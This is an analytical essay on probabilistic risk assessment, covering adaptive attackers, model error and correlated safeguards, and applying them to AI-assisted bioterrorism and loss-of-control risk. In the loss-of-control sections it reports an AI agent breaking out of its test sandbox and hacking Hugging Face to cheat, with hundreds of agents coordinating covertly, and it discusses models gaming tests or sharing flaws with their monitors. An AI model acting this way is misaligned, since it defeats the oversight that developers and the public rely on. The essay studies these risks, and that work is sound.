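An estimate can become wrong because an adversary learns of it. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives the hypothetical example of a defender who ranks five possible attacks by likelihood. If the attacker learns the ranking and avoids the top two because they are probably well defended, the two attacks ranked most likely will never happen.

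Their main example applies even when the defender's estimates are secret and correct. An attack on target A has a 30% chance of success, and an attack on target B has a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which reduces deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which reduces deaths from a successful attack on either to 200,000.

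A conventional analysis predicts an attack on B and protects B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and the attacker goes ahead. Otherwise the attacker switches to A, which succeeds 30% of the time. The expected numbers of lives saved are

protect B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

protect both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

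The conventional analysis would cost 36,000 lives on average, although both of its probabilities were right.

Firms can make the same mistake when they value safeguards. A safeguard that halves the three-risk firm's risk A prevents five events per 100 years and saves $0.8 million a year after its cost. If one in ten of the attackers it stopped caused C instead, C's probability would rise from 2% to 2.5%. That would cancel nearly all the saving, and the chance of losing over $100 million would stay at 1.5%.

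Researchers disagree about how much this damages probabilistic methods. Cox's *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008) criticises the formula behind several American methods for protecting infrastructure. Ezell's *Improving Homeland Security Decisions* defends probabilistic analysis of terrorism, but grants that it has limits and recommends testing other methods alongside it. Brown and Cox's reply to Ezell, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), argues that defenders cannot give valid probabilities for actions that depend on knowledge only the attacker has.

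The objection is strongest against a single determined opponent, such as a foreign intelligence service. Ordinary fraud comes from many criminals who know little about any one firm, so its frequency is more stable, at least from one year to the next. Security staff may think about opponents more than probabilities. Oltramari and Kott (2018), in *Towards a Reconceptualisation of Cyber Risk*, found that practitioners did not use the concepts of likelihood and impact. A heat map uses both concepts and cannot represent diversion from one risk to another, so it has no advantage over a simulation, which can include diversion if experts estimate it.

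### When the model is more doubtful than the event

A very small probability is only as reliable as the argument that produced it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a standard rule of probability. If X is the catastrophe and S means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | S) P(S) + P(X | not S) P(not S).

A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the report contains no serious flaw. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The overall probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

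Serious flaws are not that rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. In 1954, the American nuclear test Castle Bravo released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers' model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. A particle collider at Brookhaven ran for five years on a safety argument that ignored the bias that arises because nobody could have observed a world in which such a disaster had already destroyed the Earth. The corrected risk estimate was still tiny. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that a physicist spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from a later collider would destroy the Earth. The chance of an error in the physics must have been far larger than that.

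The same reasoning applies to risk A. The yearly chance of losing over $10 billion is one in 15 million with lognormal losses and 0.026% with Pareto losses. If the Pareto has a 1% chance of being right, the overall chance is about one in 375,000, or 40 times the lognormal figure. The firm's chance of losing over $100 million, by contrast, is 1.5% under either distribution.

The chance of a flaw and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw are also guesses, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot. If the chance of catastrophe given a flaw were one in 100,000 instead of one in a thousand, the total in the first example would still be 11 times the report's figure. Nor does the argument imply that every action is too dangerous. Without a plausible mechanism, we have no reason to think that dropping a pencil is more likely to destroy the world than not dropping it.

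This objection applies only partly to heat maps. Their lowest band might be labelled "once in 100 years" or "remote", so nobody can use one to claim a probability of one in a billion. An analyst can get the same protection by setting a floor on reported probabilities. If there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong, and in that case a 10% chance of losing more than some amount, the reported probability of exceeding that amount should be at least 0.1%. That 0.1% is already the three-risk firm's limit for losses over $500 million.

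### Partial remedies

Scoring forecasts of frequent events is the best available answer to the objection that nobody can check the estimates. The three-risk firm's model gives a 25% yearly chance of losing over $1 million. If losses exceeded $1 million in six of the next ten years, the model would be in serious doubt, because a correct model would produce six or more such years only about 2% of the time. Experts can also forecast how many staff will open test phishing emails next month. A good record on such questions is some reason to trust the experts, but it doesn't test their estimates of rare losses.

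Sensitivity analysis and a record of sources both make it harder to mistake guesses for measurements. Beside C's 2%, the analyst should note that it is the average of two experts' opinions, the date they gave them, and that no loss data support it. Le's checklist for risk models includes recording each parameter's source, and his review warns of models whose inputs come from the same experts who validate them.

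Sensitivity analysis then shows whether the doubtful inputs could change the decision. Suppose the firm can afford only one safeguard and looks only at average costs. Halving C is the better choice if C's yearly probability is above about 2.3%, and halving A is better if it is below. The experts therefore need to agree only on which side of 2.3% the probability lies, but their estimates of 0.5% and 3.5% are on opposite sides.

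Probability bounds express that kind of ignorance without choosing a single figure. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes them as ranges of possible probabilities. Unlike an average over the experts, a range does not imply that its middle is more likely than its ends. Bounds can also allow for unknown dependence. If two events have probabilities p and q, the chance that at least one happens satisfies

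max(p, q) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ p + q,

whatever the connection between them. Risk A has a 0.5% chance of costing over $100 million, and C's chance is between 0.25% and 1.75%, depending on the expert. The chance that at least one of them does is therefore between 0.5% and 2.25%. The firm's limit is 1%, so it does not know whether it complies.

This range is more honest than "1.5%" when the probabilities cannot be verified, but somebody still has to choose which end to act on. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* notes that a regulator could use the lower end to avoid unnecessary rules, or use a more pessimistic figure. Bounds on the inputs also cannot account for a scenario that the model leaves out. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), experts on catastrophic risks from AI disagree about the structure of the scenarios as well as the parameter values.

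Robust decision rules let an analyst choose an action without settling on one probability distribution. Brown and Cox recommend minimising the highest expected loss across all the probabilities that the defender cannot rule out. This mainly answers the objection about adaptive attackers. In their example, a successful attack on either target kills 200,000 people if the defender protects both lightly, but could kill a million at the unprotected target if the defender protects only one.

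For the three-risk firm, the yearly cost of each safeguard plus the losses that remain would be as follows.

| C's yearly probability | Halve A | Halve C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $3.1m | $4.6m |
| 2% (average) | $5.5m | $5.8m |
| 3.5% | $8.0m | $7.0m |

A firm that averages the experts' estimates would halve A. Under Brown and Cox's rule it would halve C, because the highest cost after halving C is $7.0 million, compared with $8.0 million after halving A. A different robust rule minimises regret, the extra cost of having made the wrong choice. Halving C could cost $1.4 million more than halving A, while halving A could cost at most $1.0 million more than halving C, so a firm using this rule would halve A. A firm that avoids relying on a single probability must still choose a rule and judge which estimates are credible enough to include.

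The most useful remedy for model error is a second argument that does not share the first one's weaknesses. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed and their flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Ord and colleagues also recommend independent replication and a "red team" that tries to show the risk is real. At a company, a colleague could rebuild the simulation from the written assumptions without looking at the original spreadsheet. This would catch many formula mistakes, but not a mistaken assumption that both versions share. Formula mistakes are common. Audits that Ord and colleagues cite put the error rate in working spreadsheets at about 88%.

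## Extending the method to mass-casualty and loss-of-control risks

A company that draws a loss curve for fraud has some records of past fraud, can lose no more than it is worth, and has a board with the authority to accept the risk on the owners' behalf. An analyst drawing the same curve for an AI-assisted epidemic has much less to work with, and even less for loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims of their own and people can no longer stop them. Murray and colleagues split an AI risk into steps and ask experts to estimate each one. They intend this method to cover both epidemics and loss of control, but have tested it extensively only on cybercrime.

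| Input | Fraud at one firm | Biological misuse of AI | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event rate | Incident and claims records | A few past attempts, no deliberate epidemic | No past catastrophe, no agreed unit to count |
| Chain of steps | Records and tests for most steps | Trials can measure some steps, such as laboratory work | Tests of single safeguards, which may share a weakness |
| Size of harm | Past claims | Natural epidemics | Nothing comparable |
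| Tolerance | Set by the board | No agreed limit | No agreed limit |

### An estimate for biological misuse

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the yearly chance that one person or a very small group releases an engineered virus and starts an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. The model multiplies six factors, including the number of people with the education and money to try, and the shares who could make a known virus in a laboratory, would get past practical obstacles such as the police, and would want to cause such an epidemic.

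| Group | People with the means | Able to carry it out | Would try each year, per million | Product of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with laboratory PhDs | 150,000 | 22,000 | 0.3 | 0.66% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.30% |
| Others | 200 million | 49,000 | 0.01 | 0.05% |

The products add up to a 1% chance of an attack per year. Righetti gives an attack about a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, and his simulation puts the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.15%. He bases his estimate of the death toll on natural epidemics and gets an average of about 2.5 million.

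Righetti considers the evidence strong for the number of people and the size of epidemics, but weak for laboratory success, the wish to attack and the chance of an epidemic. In a survey, biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) split into two camps on whether any known virus design could cause an epidemic. Righetti puts the chance that one could at 40%. His yearly estimate of 0.15% is therefore an average of two cases, close to zero if no known design would work and about 0.4% if one would. This is parameter uncertainty, so it would not average out over the years.

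Righetti then estimates the uplift, the increase in risk from using AI. He supposes that a randomised trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza from 1% to 11%. He also supposes that AI helps them write attack plans that expert judges rate as satisfactory. The number of capable people then rises elevenfold, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, to 1.05%, because most of the newly capable people are in groups that he thinks are much less likely to try. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis, and their median estimates were 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. They had read his reasoning, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be.

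Righetti estimates 2,000 expected deaths a year without AI help and 14,000 with it. At $8.75 million per life, he values the increase at about $100 billion a year. But these figures are medians of his simulated results, and the expected annual loss requires the average. His 90% intervals are wide, from 146 to 35,000 deaths without AI help and from about 1,200 to 305,000 with it. If the results are roughly lognormal, the averages are about four times the medians, or 8,000 and 58,000 deaths. The increase would then come to more than $400 billion a year at the same value per life.

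The model supplies one point on an F–N curve. At 10,000 deaths, the curve's height is 0.15% without AI and 1.05% with it. The average death toll also depends heavily on the curve's tail. Most of the sources that Righetti compares imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but excluding epidemics that kill over 100 million lowers that range to 0.4 million to 1.1 million.

The historical record cannot show which estimate is right. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of recent biological attacks puts an upper limit on their frequency, but the limit is loose. Even 50 years without a deliberate epidemic would rule out only yearly probabilities above about 6%. Trials are more useful because they can measure laboratory success, one of the weakest inputs, without anyone having to wait for an attack, though they cannot measure how many people want to cause an epidemic.

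In GovAI's later *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) asked experts and forecasters about damage in dollars from malware that spreads by itself and destroys data. Answers in dollars are easier to place on a loss curve. When respondents considered a case in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite tools, their median probability of at least one attack causing $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected damages rose two- to fivefold.

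### No baseline for loss of control

Loss of control has no equivalent of Righetti's 150,000 biologists. An analyst could count AI models, copies of a model, hours of use or completed tasks, and each choice would give a different event rate.

There have been smaller incidents, but they are hard to count. *Machine State of Mind*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, describes how an OpenAI agent under test broke out of its isolated environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find information that would help it cheat. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack and communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Because the agents were working together, the attack is closer to a single event, and counting it as 700 separate failures would make the data look far richer than they are. It is also unknown what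 share of such incidents would grow into a catastrophe, whereas Righetti could at least use natural epidemics to estimate the step from outbreak to mass death.

The chain of steps is also less certain. An analyst can base a model of human attackers on what earlier attackers did, but an AI system might take a route that nobody has listed. Stelling and colleagues warn that AI systems might conceal dangerous capabilities or get around the restrictions placed on them, so a good test result could be a product of that behavior.

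### When one cause defeats every safeguard

Suppose a developer relies on five safeguards, each of which fails 10% of the time: safety training, tests before release, a second AI system that monitors the first, limits on which computers the model can reach, and human review. The chance that all five fail together depends almost entirely on how strongly their failures are correlated.

| Connection between the failures | Chance that all five fail |
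|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 100,000 |
| A shared cause defeats all five 0.1% of the time | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Once the first has failed, each of the others has a 50% chance of failing | 1 in 160 |
| A shared cause defeats all five 1% of the time | about 1 in 100 |
| One cause is behind every failure | 1 in 10 |

Someone who tested the safeguards one at a time would find the same 10% failure rate in every row, and could not tell from those tests that the true risk might be 10,000 times the figure calculated by assuming independent failures.

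A single cause could defeat several safeguards. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could pass the release tests and then fool the human reviewers. If the monitor is a copy of the model it watches, both may have the same flaw. Limits on computer access seem more independent, but the model could find a software bug that the designers missed. Murray and colleagues note that simple ways of combining safety arguments often rely on problematic assumptions of independence.

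The correct calculation multiplies conditional probabilities. If F₁ to F₅ are the failures, then

P(all fail) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F₅ | F₁, F₂, F₃, F₄).

An expert should therefore estimate how often the monitor would miss a model that had already passed the release tests, which may be far more often than it misses an ordinary fault. The developer can also test all five safeguards together, but would need about 300,000 attempts without a joint failure to show with 95% confidence that all five fail together less than once in 100,000 attempts. The model would also have to behave during the tests as it does in real use.

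Biological misuse has a shared cause too, because one AI model could help with both the laboratory work and the attack plan. If the model tripled an attacker's chance of getting past each of two barriers, the chance of getting past both would rise ninefold.

### Keeping the bands

Some analysts respond to this uncertainty by keeping a matrix. Murray and colleagues describe a probabilistic risk assessment for AI by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), who start from a model's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, and trace the paths by which these could lead to harm. They then place each scenario in a risk matrix with ten levels. Its severity levels run from marginal to globally catastrophic, and its likelihood levels have stated odds. The probability of a harmful scenario is

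P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse).

The bands are deliberately coarse, spanning orders of magnitude, which suits experts who can tell 1% from 0.01% but not 1% from 2%. Stating odds also avoids the worst fault of ordinary heat maps, which is that their scores have no fixed relation to probability. The formula does not assume that the steps are independent.

The drawback is that the resulting range is very wide. If each of the three probabilities lies in a band whose top is ten times its bottom, the highest possible product is 1,000 times the lowest. A formula built around misuse also needs rewriting for loss of control, where there may be no misuser. And a matrix of separate scenarios does not show their combined probability, which a limit on total risk would apply to.

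### What 272 experts estimated

Saeri and colleagues also used bands in their survey of experts on AI risk. The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The panel came from 37 countries, and 214 people completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 risks, and experts rated only those they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years.

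If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Dangerous AI capabilities ranked highest at 21.5%, or about 4.7% a year if the risk is constant. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the panel put only five risks above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%. Its estimate for AI misalignment, the risk closest to loss of control, fell eight percentage points to 9%.

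In these answers, the experts spread their points over ordered levels, so adding the points from the top down gives the chance of each level or worse. These sums do not give the far end of a loss curve, because the levels do not form one scale. "Severe" financial loss ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" begins at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits no level. The levels also mix deaths and money with damage to privacy and democracy, and an expert who gave 15% to catastrophe may have had any of these in mind.

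No one can combine the 24 answers into a total either, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the joint probability. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would mean an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but if the risks overlap completely, the chance is only that of the largest, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues think the outcomes are probably correlated. Many of their categories do overlap, since an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

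The panel's accuracy is unknown too. Its members were specialists in AI risk with no tested forecasting record, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Earlier forecasting tournaments estimated probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for far larger disasters, such as one killing 800 million people. The survey is good evidence that many specialists are seriously worried. To produce a curve, it would have to ask about one kind of harm at a time, leave no gaps between the amounts, and include a question about all AI risks together.

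### What developers say they will accept

A loss exceedance curve is of little use for deciding whether to release a model unless someone has stated how much risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues reviewed the safety frameworks of 12 AI developers in December 2025 and found none that combined the severity of harm with a probability. None explained how the company had decided what risk to accept.

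Some developers came closer than others. OpenAI defined severe harm by numbers of casualties and dollars, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. Meta listed outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from scams, without giving an amount. Google DeepMind referred to a heightened risk of severe harm without defining either term. It set no acceptance criteria for misalignment because it considered its thresholds there exploratory. Cohere rated harms from low to very high, as a heat map does. xAI has since dropped its figures for deaths and damage.

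The review covered what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do. SaferAI, which carried out the review, also helped one of the 12 companies, G42, write its framework. But the central finding is easy to check by looking for probabilities in the frameworks.

A definition of severe harm without a probability cannot separate acceptable models from unacceptable ones. Righetti estimates that, even without AI, the world has a 0.15% yearly chance of a man-made epidemic far worse than OpenAI's threshold. Any model that raises this chance contributes to severe harm, whether it raises it slightly or a hundredfold. Righetti has the same problem when he suggests that $100 billion of extra expected deaths a year would meet OpenAI's definition, because he is comparing a yearly average with the size of a single event.

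The law gives developers little reason to be more precise. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for risk management. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates the framework it published. A violation would be easier to prove against a developer that wrote "no more than 0.1% a year" than against one that promised to avoid unacceptable risk.

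### Who may accept a risk to the public

The choice of risk standard already affects whose harm counts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two international standards. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which for a company can mean its own objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. A board has the authority to accept risks to the company's objectives, but no obvious authority to accept a risk of death for people who neither own the company nor use its products.

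Public authorities set the risk limits for aircraft and chemical plants. The US aviation regulator requires that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A limit for AI should instead apply to society's total yearly risk, because a model running as a million copies at once accumulates a billion hours in six weeks, and the aviation rule would therefore allow almost nine catastrophes a year. The regulator would then have to divide the total limit among developers.

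A legislature, or a regulator it has authorised, could set such a limit after consulting the public, as the British safety regulator did for industrial hazards. But an epidemic would not stop at the border, and people in other countries have no vote on the limit. An international agreement would be more legitimate but much harder to reach. In the meantime, a government can at least limit what developers on its own territory do.

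Developers would still have to supply much of the evidence, because they know their models best. But they gain from a low estimate, as banks did when their own models determined how much capital they had to hold. So the regulator would need people who can rebuild the estimate and question its assumptions, especially those about independence.

### What insurers have modelled

Insurers have a financial reason to estimate rare disasters, but in 2026 their work on AI was still at an early stage. *Machine State of Mind*, published in September by the cyber risk modelling firm CyberCube, sorts AI losses into six families of events. One family, physical perils, includes harmful biological agents. Another covers failures in the AI supply chain, such as a flaw in one foundation model that affects thousands of companies at once. The subtitle describes a framework for quantifying the risk, but the report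 contains no probabilities or loss curve. It leaves its grid of event families and policy types blank for each insurer to fill in.

Part of the difficulty, according to Laux and colleagues, is that an outside scan can reveal that a company uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but not what the company uses it for or what the model may do without approval. Reinsurance News, citing research by the reinsurer Swiss Re, reports that data on AI losses remain very limited.

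CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* gives a 25% chance that cyber insurers' loss ratio, the share of premiums they pay out in claims, rises 10 percentage points above plan in a year. It gives a 10% chance of a 20-point rise and a low single-digit chance of a 30-point rise. These figures are points on an exceedance curve for insurers' finances, which excludes deaths, uninsured losses and anything above a policy's limit.

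Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*, describes a September study by Swiss Re's research institute and the London School of Economics, based on the risk disclosures of 91 large American companies. It argues that the private sector cannot bear extreme cyber losses that strike many companies at once, and calls for a mix of public money, insurance and capital markets. If governments are to pay for these losses, they have reason to commission an estimate of them, because insurers do not need to model losses they will never cover.

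### Figures as a check and as cover

Murray and colleagues argue that numbers make it easier to find out why experts disagree and to learn from mistakes. A forecast that damage will rise tenfold is much easier to prove wrong than a forecast of a "significant" rise. Righetti's model supports the point about disagreement. It shows that much of the dispute about biological risk is over whether a suitable virus design is already known and how many people would use it, so researchers know where better evidence would matter most. Outsiders can also enforce a limit if it is stated in numbers.

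But a wide estimate lets people pick the number that suits them. Righetti's 90% interval for the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI help runs from 0.15% to almost 13%. A developer eager to release a model could quote the low end, which equals Righetti's central estimate without AI, an opponent could quote the high end, and either could call the resulting decision evidence-based. An analyst who wrongly assumed that five safeguards were independent could also report a risk of 1 in 100,000 when the true risk was 1 in 100, and a board might find that figure more reassuring than a green cell on a heat map.

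What people commit to beforehand determines whether the figures constrain a decision. Suppose a regulator allows AI to add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. Righetti's central estimates imply an increase of 0.9 points and his reviewers' imply 0.5, so the model fails on either estimate and the regulator doesn't have to decide who is right. If the limit were 0.7 points, the model would fail on his estimates and pass on theirs. A developer allowed to pick an estimate after seeing both could pass by choosing the lower one, so the regulator should name the estimators and the rule for combining their answers before they begin.
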